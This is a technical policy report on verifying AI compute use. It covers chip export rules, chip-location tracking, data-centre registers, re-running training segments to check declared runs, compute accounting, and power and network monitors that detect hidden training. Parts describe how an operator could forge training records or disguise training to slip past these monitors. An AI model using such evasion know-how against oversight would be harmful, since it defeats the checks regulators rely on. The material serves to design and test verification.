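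The monthly reports are the nearest thing here to a register of known chips. They show who received how many chips of which type, which an inspector would need to know before visiting a site to count them. But each report describes a sale, and the rule does not require the exporter to update it if the chips move or another customer rents them. The owner or operator must apply for a licence if the use later changes to a restricted one, though a failure to apply will go unnoticed unless somebody checks.

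BIS has to know what the chips are computing to apply the exemption for recommender systems, but under the rule it receives only the supplier's filing. An auditor would need some form of workload classification to tell whether 1,000 chips were ranking products or training a language model.

BIS can check such information on site, but it has been slow to do so. Its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, began in 2024. BIS asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the case has since passed to the Justice Department. The request for records came at least four months after the investigation began. Monthly reports would shorten that delay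 because officials would already have the seller's figures.

The legal basis for the part on rented computing is uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A data-centre operator challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS itself once thought it needed a new law.

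### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act would deal with chips that are moved after delivery. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has yet to pass this one.

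The details come from the version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a sponsor of the bill offered in June, and the final text may differ. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The term covers three quite different things:

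- Inspectors regularly visit the buyer's site and count the chips.
- An American-based company with continuous control of the chips certifies that none is missing.
- The chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.

The choice of method matters for an audit budget because site visits use the most inspector time, though they do not depend on the operator's word. Company certificates cost the government almost nothing but are only as reliable as the company. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute, concluded that the signal method was the cheapest, and that MIT Technology Review considers it the hardest of the three to get around. The bill would let the department vary the method by region and company, so it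 could reserve visits for the riskiest places.

Huizenga's version would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and to demand that information from anyone in the supply chain. The rules could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, but this too is optional.

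The register would not cover chips inside the United States. The text does not direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or a switch that disables a diverted chip. The duty would start with chips exported or transferred once the rules are in force, probably from late 2027. The department could add earlier exports to its record, but those chips might not have a mechanism to confirm their location.

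In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a similar check of its own, which would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips the companies have and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. The claim that the software will serve government audits comes from Nvidia, and press reports of the announcement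 do not describe BIS using it in an audit.

Fleet Intelligence uses a program that the customer installs on its servers. The program collects readings from the chips and sends them to a service run by Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, cryptographic checks can also confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered. For older chips such as the H100, the auditor has to rely more on the software and on the customer who runs it.

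In its announcement, Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or exactly how an audit would establish a chip's location. It has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that, as recently as early November, participation was voluntary except for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

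The software also covers only a small share of the world's AI compute. It monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as four H100s, together they would be about 2% of the computing power chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, and that total has grown since.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, because a missing chip would count against its export compliance. BIS could rely less on Nvidia's data by counting the chips itself at a random sample of monitored sites. If its counts matched Nvidia's, BIS would have grounds to trust the data from the sites it did not visit.

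### Registers of data centres

The EU keeps a register of data centres as part of its energy policy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in the details, operators must report to a European database every year if their computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough power for roughly 390 H100s at about 1,275 watts each. Running at full speed for a year, those chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP, so the smallest sites covered could just about complete a training run at the AI Act's threshold.

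Operators report figures such as installed power, electricity and water use, but not what chips they use or who their customers are, so a bank's servers and an AI cluster of the same size may look much alike in the database. An auditor could still use it to list large sites and then ask the operators of the largest what equipment they have. The second step would need a new legal power, because neither the energy rules nor the AI Act requires operators to list their chips.

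China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. This duty has no compute threshold, so the filings do not give an auditor a list of large training runs or the clusters used for them.

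### How the rules match the four checks

The table compares the rules with the four checks that Baker and colleagues propose. "Partly" means that someone must provide relevant information or that officials can demand it, even if nobody routinely verifies it.

| Rule | Accurate reports | Required properties | Full accounting | No hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Partly, developers reported runs | Partly, developers reported safety tests | No | Partly, owners reported the largest clusters |
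| EU AI Act | Partly, the Commission can demand documents | Yes, for models on the EU market | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Partly, on safety measures and incidents | Partly, through developers' own assessments | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly, through annual audits from 2028 | Partly, through the same audits | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No |
| US remote-access rule | Partly, on chip sales and customers | No | No | Partly, for some exports |
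| Chip Security Act (pending) | Partly, on location | No | No | Partly, for exported chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | Partly, on chip identity and location | No | No | Partly, at some foreign cloud companies |
| EU energy register | Partly, on energy use | No | No | Partly, as a list of large sites |

The third column has no "yes" or "partly". Several rules help an auditor learn where chips are, and others help it judge a finished model, but none requires a data centre to show what its available chip-hours were used for. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires a provider to document the compute used for an individual model, but it doesn't require the provider to explain what the rest of its cluster was used for.

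The reporting in the fourth column covers less than it appears to. The American chip rules concern exports, so they do not give officials a list of clusters inside the United States, where several of the leading developers train their models. Outside the five high-risk countries, a sale to an unrestricted buyer in a friendly country may be recorded only in the seller's files. Chips that Chinese firms design, make and use in China do not appear in these reports either.

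Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP on 2,000 H100s, which takes between five and thirteen months at realistic speeds. What officials learn depends on where the chips are and who uses them:

- **Malaysia, with a Chinese customer.** The chips add up to about 32 million TPP, far above the limit, so the supplier or the data centre needs a licence. BIS learns of the cluster and the customer if the data centre checks its customers honestly.
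- **Malaysia, with an American owner and customer.** The exporter lists the chips in its monthly report. BIS learns that the cluster exists but not that a training run is taking place.
- **Germany, with a European customer.** The data centre reports its electricity use, and the developer notifies the Commission if it intends to put the model on the EU market. The two reports go to different officials for different purposes, and neither has to mention the other.
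- **Texas, with an American customer.** The run is too small for SB 53, the export rules do not apply, and the AI Act matters only if the company offers the model in Europe. If it keeps the model to itself, none of these rules obliges anyone to report the run or the cluster.

The 2023 order would not have required a report on the Texas run either, because both of its thresholds were far higher. An American auditor would learn of the run only if the domestic cluster threshold were at most 2,000 H100s, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is a fiftieth of the order's cluster threshold.

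## Checking a declared training run

Suppose a company reports that it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 H100s over 120 days. The auditor has to find out whether the run took place as described and whether it obeyed the rules. Shavit's design for monitoring AI chips includes a procedure for checking the company's description, and researchers have since improved several parts of that procedure.

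### What the operator records

The first evidence comes from the chips. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and spread them across the cluster. Every training step changes the shards, so each one reflects all the training so far. Under Shavit's plan, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the work at random moments and save a copy of the shard, called a weight snapshot, to the operator's storage. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them in advance could prepare.

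The chip also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The auditor learns nothing secret from the hash, but the operator can no longer replace the snapshot.

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The company's 40,000 chips would therefore produce about 480,000 snapshots in 120 days. More frequent snapshots would slow training more, since the chips work in step and may all have to wait while one of them saves its shard.

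During the run, the operator also keeps a training transcript, which consists of:

- the training data, in the order in which the model processed them;
- the settings, including the random seed that fixes the model's starting weights;
- checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals, each perhaps several terabytes in size.

At first the auditor receives only hashes of the transcript. The operator has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because the auditor can't tell from a shard how large a run it came from. Developers run so many experiments that keeping these transcripts could be more work than documenting the large runs.

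### How the auditor tests the record

The auditor inspects a random sample of chips and reads the hashes stored for them. The smaller the run it wants to catch, the more chips it must sample. For each hash, the operator must provide the matching snapshot and a transcript of the training that produced it. The auditor then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from the transcript. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps in between on the recorded data, and passes the segment if the result is within a small tolerance of the later checkpoint. It also checks that the transcript leads to the weights in the snapshot, which ties the transcript to a physical chip.

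Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised this kind of partial re-running in 2021 under the name proof of learning. They wanted to let a developer prove that it owned a model, since a thief would have the finished weights but not the training history. Shavit points out that an auditor's problem is harder, because the operator has the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to forge a false one. By 2023 researchers had found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit knew of no replacement with a proof of security.

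Baker and colleagues separate two things the auditor needs to know. The declared work must actually lead to the claimed result, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing record without doing that work. Re-running segments tests only whether the work leads to the result. To make forgery impractical, they and Shavit propose several further requirements:

- The operator generates the starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so it cannot present a half-trained model as a fresh start.
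- It registers the data and settings before training, when nobody knows what weights will come out.
- Each checkpoint shows signs of a normal run. Models briefly remember the data they have just seen, for example, and their weights do not suddenly jump.
- The auditor keeps some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

Baker and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited experiments on such tests, and a new kind of forgery might pass them all. Registering the data in advance also fails when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. The method is therefore weakest for this kind of post-training, which developers of reasoning models rely on.

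If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that the operator trained this model on these data with about this much compute. To find out whether the company's product runs on the same model, the auditor also has to compare the weights in use with the final checkpoint.

### Why the auditor cannot re-run everything

Repeating the company's whole run would take another 4.8 million chip-days. The result still would not match exactly, and the company would have to hand over its most valuable secrets. Research in 2025 and 2026 has made good progress on reducing the compute needed and dealing with inexact matches, but less on protecting the company's secrets.

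Re-running a random sample of training segments takes little computing, but the trainer has to store enough checkpoints for the auditor to start anywhere. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training in scientific work, limits this storage. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw that the trainer cannot predict then decides which segments will be checked. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

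*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to make each check smaller. The company doing the training records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer their hashes. The customer can then choose a few layers and steps to verify instead of repeating whole steps. The method is for fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model, but a government with a small inspection cluster would have the same use for it.

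*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a few randomly chosen updates. The fingerprint is quick to compute. Tampering either changes it or has to alter many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to expose. On a model with 2 billion weights, the method slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, so these figures may not hold for the runs an auditor cares about. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record, although that program runs on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university lab, but much less so for a state.

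Computers round numbers after each operation, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds them. Different chips use different orders, and small differences grow over thousands of steps. The auditor has to allow for these differences, but a generous tolerance makes it easier for a dishonest operator to cheat.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest runs differ by running the same post-training on various chips and comparing the gradients, the corrections that each training step computes for the weights. Honest runs stayed within a narrow range, and the researchers treat anything outside it as a deviation. The method caught every attack they tried, including one by an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay inside the range. Three earlier methods, including proof of learning, each missed that attack in at least one setting.

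Checking added 14.3% to the computation, compared with 68% for forcing every chip to give identical results. Su and colleagues also stored checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, which cut the stored evidence by a factor of almost 2,000, and still no attack succeeded. However, they tested the method on outsourced post-training, and it does not protect the data if a dispute arises.

To protect trade secrets, Shavit proposes that both sides build a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection. The operator brings the real transcript there, the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes, and the test programs run inside. Only a short verdict comes out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". Each state would have to satisfy itself that the other had hidden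 nothing in the hardware.

Small secrets are much easier to leak than large ones. If engineers could limit any hidden leak from the cluster to 1,000 bits per second, leaking a model's trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, while leaking a page describing a new training method would take less than half a minute.

An alternative is to use security features in the AI chips. In confidential computing, both parties load encrypted material that only a program they have both approved can open, and the chip signs the result. Nvidia's H100 has such a feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feature as needing more research before governments can rely on it for oversight. Baker and colleagues also expect that capable hackers could break current versions.

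Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for trusted hardware, because they show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it. They are still far too slow for large runs. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a trillion-weight model could take up to 28 hours, and a large run may have hundreds of thousands of updates.

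*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that records a data centre's traffic without using any processor that both sides have to trust. Its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The operator would still have to send any data the auditor questions to a confidential facility for checking.

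Confidentiality is probably the main reason that rival states could not immediately start re-running segments of each other's training runs. It is less of an obstacle for a domestic regulator, which can punish officials who leak a company's secrets.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the company divides its 120-day run into a million segments of about ten seconds each, and the auditor re-runs 0.1% of them, chosen at random. That takes about 4,800 chip-days, or about five days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s that works as efficiently as the company's.

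Each false segment has a 99.9% chance of not being chosen, so the probability that none of n false segments is chosen is 0.999^n. This is about 37% for 1,000 false segments and about 10% for 2,300. The company could therefore expect to get away with falsifying a few hundred segments, but probably not a few thousand. In this example, 2,300 segments are 0.23% of the run, or 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The result depends on how finely the company divides the run. With 10,000 segments, a 0.1% sample contains ten. If 1,000 segments were false, the sample would still miss all of them about 35% of the time, but they would make up a tenth of the run, or 10^25 FLOP, as much as the EU's reporting threshold for a whole model. Shorter segments make random checks far more effective for the same amount of re-running, but they also require many more checkpoints, so the savings in storage matter.

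What counts is the number of segments in the sample and the share of segments that are false:

| Share of segments that are false | Re-runs for 90% detection | Re-runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

If a company invents a whole transcript, almost every segment is false, and re-running a handful will expose the fraud. If it falsifies only a few segments, the auditor would have to re-run thousands to catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that cover every segment using little compute, with re-running as a more thorough check on a few. For the same reason, they limit their aims to methods that could confirm that 90% of a model's training data obeyed a rule, but not necessarily all of it.

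The figures in the table apply only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed it only half the time, the probability that a 0.1% sample exposes none of 1,000 false segments would rise from 37% to 61%.

Honest operators will sometimes fail too. When Su and colleagues reused their tolerance for different data and chips, it wrongly rejected an average of 0.055% of honest work. If that rate applied independently to each segment, an honest company would fail at least one of 230 re-runs about 12% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, just above the worst they saw when the training setup stayed the same, the chance of at least one failure would be 68%. An auditor therefore cannot treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating, and should first repeat the segment on other hardware and check the segments next to it.

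### Whether the run obeyed the rules

A transcript may be accurate and still describe a forbidden run. Some rules are easy to check once the auditor trusts the transcript. The auditor can calculate the total FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data, and can see from the settings how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Rules about what the data contain or what the model can do are much harder to check.

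Baker and colleagues list several ways to inspect data inside a confidential facility. A program can compare word or symbol frequencies with those normal for the type of data the operator claims to have used. The operator can show where a random sample came from, such as a position in a public dataset. An AI model can read the data and flag suspicious parts. These methods all work best on ordinary text. Developers increasingly train on data written by other models, which can look odd for legitimate reasons, so the inspections may raise many false alarms.

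Liu and Sharma's method lets an auditor test whether a particular piece of data was used in training, even if the auditor has only the finished model and the signed record. It would suit a rule that bans training on a known list of dangerous documents. It is less useful for enforcing a ban on a whole subject, because the auditor must already have the text it is looking for.

Code is easier to constrain than data. Nearly all training programs calculate the model's error, work out how each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to submit code separated into these three parts. The auditor can then replace the second part with its own version and check that the results match. In their example, the rule for adjusting the weights must fit into fewer than 10,000 characters, which leaves little room to hide anything. Operators might have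 to write a second version of their software for the audit, though, because code that runs fast is rarely separated this way.

Evaluations test what the finished model does, for example whether it gives useful help with building a weapon. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the evaluators have the right model as one of the main difficulties. The transcript contains the final weights, so the auditor can confirm this by comparing hashes. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried out confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

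An auditor might know exactly how a company trained a model, down to the random seed, and still be unable to say whether the model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages, and better security won't change that. An audit can give a fairly firm answer on whether a run stayed within a limit on total FLOP, but for a rule against dangerous abilities, it can show only that the model passed the tests available at the time. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the code securely so that auditors can examine it again when their methods improve. A company that expects to be in business for decades might take the prospect of a later examination seriously.

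### Evaluators inside the company

Outside specialists working inside a company could learn much that isn't in any transcript. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord on outside auditors.

An embedded evaluator can follow a run as it happens and ask researchers why they changed a setting. The evaluator may also notice that a team is working on an undeclared model, which re-running segments could never reveal. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, so evaluators could start work long before anyone builds a trusted cluster.

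The weakness of the arrangement is that the company grants the access. Like the accord, the pledges are voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news. They would be more credible if someone other than the company paid them, if the company could not dismiss them, and if they could report directly to a regulator. They also see only what happens around them, so they could miss work in a large company's other offices and rented data centres.

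China and the United States seem unlikely to exchange embedded evaluators at their leading developers, given what the evaluators would learn. Shavit expects some operators to refuse even short visits and suggests they could send the selected chips to a neutral site for inspection instead. Embedded evaluators are therefore mainly a tool for domestic oversight.

### What the effort buys

Spot checks need modest computing power. Even if developers declared 80 new models a year, the top of the range forecast for the years to 2028, and each took 10^26 FLOP, re-running 0.1% of every run would keep at most about 1,700 H100s busy all year. The auditor's main cost is staff, because the number of inspectors has to grow in step with the number of declared runs.

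The checks would take much more compute from operators than from auditors. If the 19% slowdown that Liu and Sharma measured also applied to the company's 120-day run, it would use up about 900,000 chip-days, or 190 times as much as the auditor's 0.1% sample. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. He adds that the arms-control treaties with the strictest checks have not always been the ones that states obeyed.

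The audits also concentrate on the firms least likely to be hiding a forbidden model, since a firm hiding one would rather not declare the run. They are still worth doing, because they catch careless companies and discourage others from disguising forbidden runs as permitted ones. But after the first few hundred re-runs, each further one adds less to the chance of detection. In the table, going from 90% to 99% detection doubles the work.

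A perfect result would also leave most of the company's computing unexamined. Suppose it owns 200,000 H100s. The declared run used 40,000 of them for 120 days, and the other 160,000 provided 19.2 million chip-days in the same period. That is enough for two to five more runs of 10^26 FLOP at the pre-training speeds Denain and Wu assume. Shavit similarly notes that companies that voluntarily published hashed transcripts would show that the method works, but not that they had trained nothing else.

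## Accounting for the rest of the computing in known data centres

An auditor cannot examine all the computing outside a declared run as closely as the run itself, and does not need to. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the auditor checks it. The operator then shows that the chip-hours without a verified use are too few for a forbidden run, so the auditor does not need to learn how they were used.

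### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and the operator hands over this register for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days:

| Declared use | Chips | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 40,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Answering customers (inference) | 35,000 | 3,150,000 |
| Experiments | 15,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 8,000 | 720,000 |
| No explanation | 2,000 | 180,000 |

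The auditor wants to rule out an unreported run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 1.16 million chip-days at full speed. The unexplained chip-days total less than a sixth of that, so the operator passes if the rest of the register is accurate.

A run can last longer than a quarter, though. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer would want to finish a leading model within about 18 months, because later it would be out of date. Over 18 months, 2,000 unexplained chips add up to 1.1 million chip-days, just short of a full run. The number of chips that may go unexplained for that long therefore depends on the size of run the auditor wants to exclude:

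| Run to exclude | Unexplained chips allowed, if they work at full speed | Unexplained chips allowed, at 35% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,100 | 6,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 210 | 600 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 21 | 60 |

The last column uses the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. Accounting could support a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at such a site, and perhaps 10^25. It could hardly support MIRI's ban at 10^24, since a site this large probably has more than 21 broken chips on any given day. The allowance also has to cover all of an operator's sites together. If an operator had ten such sites, each with 2,000 unexplained chips, those chips would be enough for nine runs of 10^26 FLOP at full speed.

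Errors in the explained part of the register matter more than the unexplained remainder. If a tenth of the chip-days listed as training, inference and experiments went to something else, that would free 9,000 chips. Those chips could do four runs of 10^26 FLOP in 18 months at full speed, or about one at realistic speeds. The 8,000 supposedly idle chips could do nearly as much. The auditor therefore has to check most lines of the register to within a few per cent.

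Small sites need registers too. Scher and Thiergart expect that violators of a ban would spread a run over several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Even a single site of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in under eight months at full speed.

### How much computing a power meter can account for

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should give some idea of how much computing took place. The auditor can own and seal the meter, and no software on the operator's chips can change the reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much an auditor can learn from such a meter if the operator is trying to mislead them.

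The same power reading can come from different amounts of computing, because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, it varied 25-fold, mostly depending on how many bits were used for each number. Even among 16-bit calculations, it varied two-fold.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the same time. The fraction shrinks as the auditor learns or assumes more:

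| What the auditor knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Power reading, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also re-runs the declared work, and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden work costs as much energy as two language-model components they tested | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

A value above 1 is possible because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. The figures are upper limits that a real operator might not reach. In an experiment, though, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity behind an energy total that an honest operator could have produced.

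The lower rows depend on knowing the clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to check it from outside. Without that check, re-running the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. Even a limit of 0.059 would be too high for the 100,000-chip site, because it equals the full-speed work of 5,900 chips, almost three times the allowance for excluding a run of 10^26 FLOP. Scaling the limit up to a whole site is only illustrative, because the researchers measured single A100s and have no version of the formula for a site.

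A meter is more useful for checking the idle chips. An A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, against about 370 under full load. By the researchers' formula, a chip with a reading in the idle range could still be doing hidden work equal to about 5% of its capacity if that work uses as much energy as the language-model components, or 26% if it uses the operations that took the least energy in their measurements. The 8,000 idle chips could therefore conceal the work of between 400 and 2,100 chips, but metering them is still far better than taking the operator's word for all 8,000.

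### Telling training from other work

Because a meter gives little information about the amount of computing, researchers have also tried to use it to identify the kind, which is called workload classification. An auditor who knows that 35,000 chips did only inference can exclude them from further checks without knowing how heavily they were used.

The chips in a large training run all calculate for part of a second, then exchange results while drawing less power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that searches a site's total power draw for the training cycle. In practice, the cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the detector uses a method from sonar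 that follows a tone as its pitch drifts.

The detector was tested on simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets also contained small background training jobs. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the detector found at least 96% of the large runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler detector that looks for a fixed rhythm found 98% when there was no drift, but only 23% when drift was moderate.

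The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so the yearly electricity totals in the EU's register of data centres are too infrequent for this method.

The researchers then tested eight ways of disguising training. In 43 of the 46 variants they tried, the detector found at least 95% of runs. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the auditor would still catch 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. More time would not help much with the rest, because the evidence did not build up at all for about one run in eight.

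In small experiments, an operator disguising a training run also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. This strengthens compute accounting, because a disguised run uses more of the chip-hours that the auditor counts. If the 93% held for large models, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 1.93 × 10^26 FLOP when disguised, and the number of chips that could safely go unexplained at the example site would rise from 2,100 to about 4,100. However, the experiments used a model with 30 million weights, and a leading model has tens of thousands of times as many.

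The detection rates come entirely from simulation. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false alarm rate would be higher than 1%. They also point out that the detector flags anything with a steady rhythm, including some large batches of inference and the small training runs that a treaty might permit.

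Kimpson's later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used real measurements, though on a much smaller scale. A sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 took about 200,000 readings a second, recording 23.4 hours of idling, training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

A detector usually learns from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson instead used only recordings of the work that the operator had declared, and the detector flagged anything that did not resemble them. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this kind of check. Because it needs no examples of cheating, an operator gains nothing by inventing a disguise that the auditor has not seen.

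The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson reports that two earlier detectors that learned from examples of training reached 97% and 98% on ordinary workloads but fell to between 43% and 88% on the hardest disguises. His tests did not include the disguise on which those detectors had done worst.

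The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson built the detector from recordings of only one kind of inference, it raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An auditor would notice that at once, but a different fault in the reference made the detector miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on permitted work. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training on the monitored chips to confirm that the alarm still works. The recordings also have to cover more than one session, because a detector using references from a few minutes of inference on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of inference from other days.

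These requirements suit a site where one company runs a few models. A general cloud data centre, where thousands of customers run different workloads, would need a reference for every kind of work. Kimpson used one chip and one model of 168 million weights, and did not test how well the method works as the number of references grows.

### When alarms outnumber inspectors

If each of 10,000 sensors raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 27,000 a day. At 15 minutes each, dealing with them would take about 850 inspectors working eight-hour days. The example site has 100,000 chips, ten times the number of sensors in this calculation.

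A single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, since it is statistically compatible with anything from about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day on 10,000 sensors. It also happened during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored permitted inference for only 0.475 hours, without an alarm, which is too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour, or 1.5 million a day on 10,000 sensors.

The site-level meters have the same problem on a different scale. A 1% false alarm rate per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day for each meter, or 29,000 a day across 10,000 meters. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number by combining each day's recordings into one verdict. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms, a rate that would produce about 15 a day across 10,000 meters. A one-day wait matters little to the auditor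 when a forbidden run would take weeks.

An auditor could also combine readings from many sensors. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies thousands of chips at once, whereas a random fault affects only one. If each of 10,000 sensors gave a false alarm 0.1% of the time, about ten would be doing so at any moment, and 100 alarms at once would be strong evidence that some were real. No one has tested this method, and it would fail if the false alarms had a common cause. For example, a company that introduces a new model on all its chips at once could set off every sensor.

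Comparing alarms with the register would remove many of the remaining alarms, because an alarm on chips that the operator has listed as training needs no visit. Any still left would be a reason to ask questions. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time on work that had nothing to do with AI, because nobody had declared that work. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have an innocent cause.

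### Recording and limiting network traffic

Auditors could also check the register by monitoring a data centre's network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a recording device that would sit where a site's network meets the outside world and send the auditor only hashes of the traffic. The operator's declared work must later match those hashes. A passive optical splitter would give the operator the same stream of hashes, so it could confirm that the device sends nothing else.

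As with re-run training segments, if 0.1% of the records were false, a few thousand random checks would probably find at least one, however much traffic there is. The records would help most with checking the inference line of the register. An auditor who knows how many answers the data centre sent out, and roughly how many chip-hours an answer takes, can judge whether 35,000 chips is a believable number for inference.

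The device is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the data centre undetected, but it would not stop the training itself. It works only if guards or cameras make sure that no other cable or radio link bypasses it. So far it exists only as a design.

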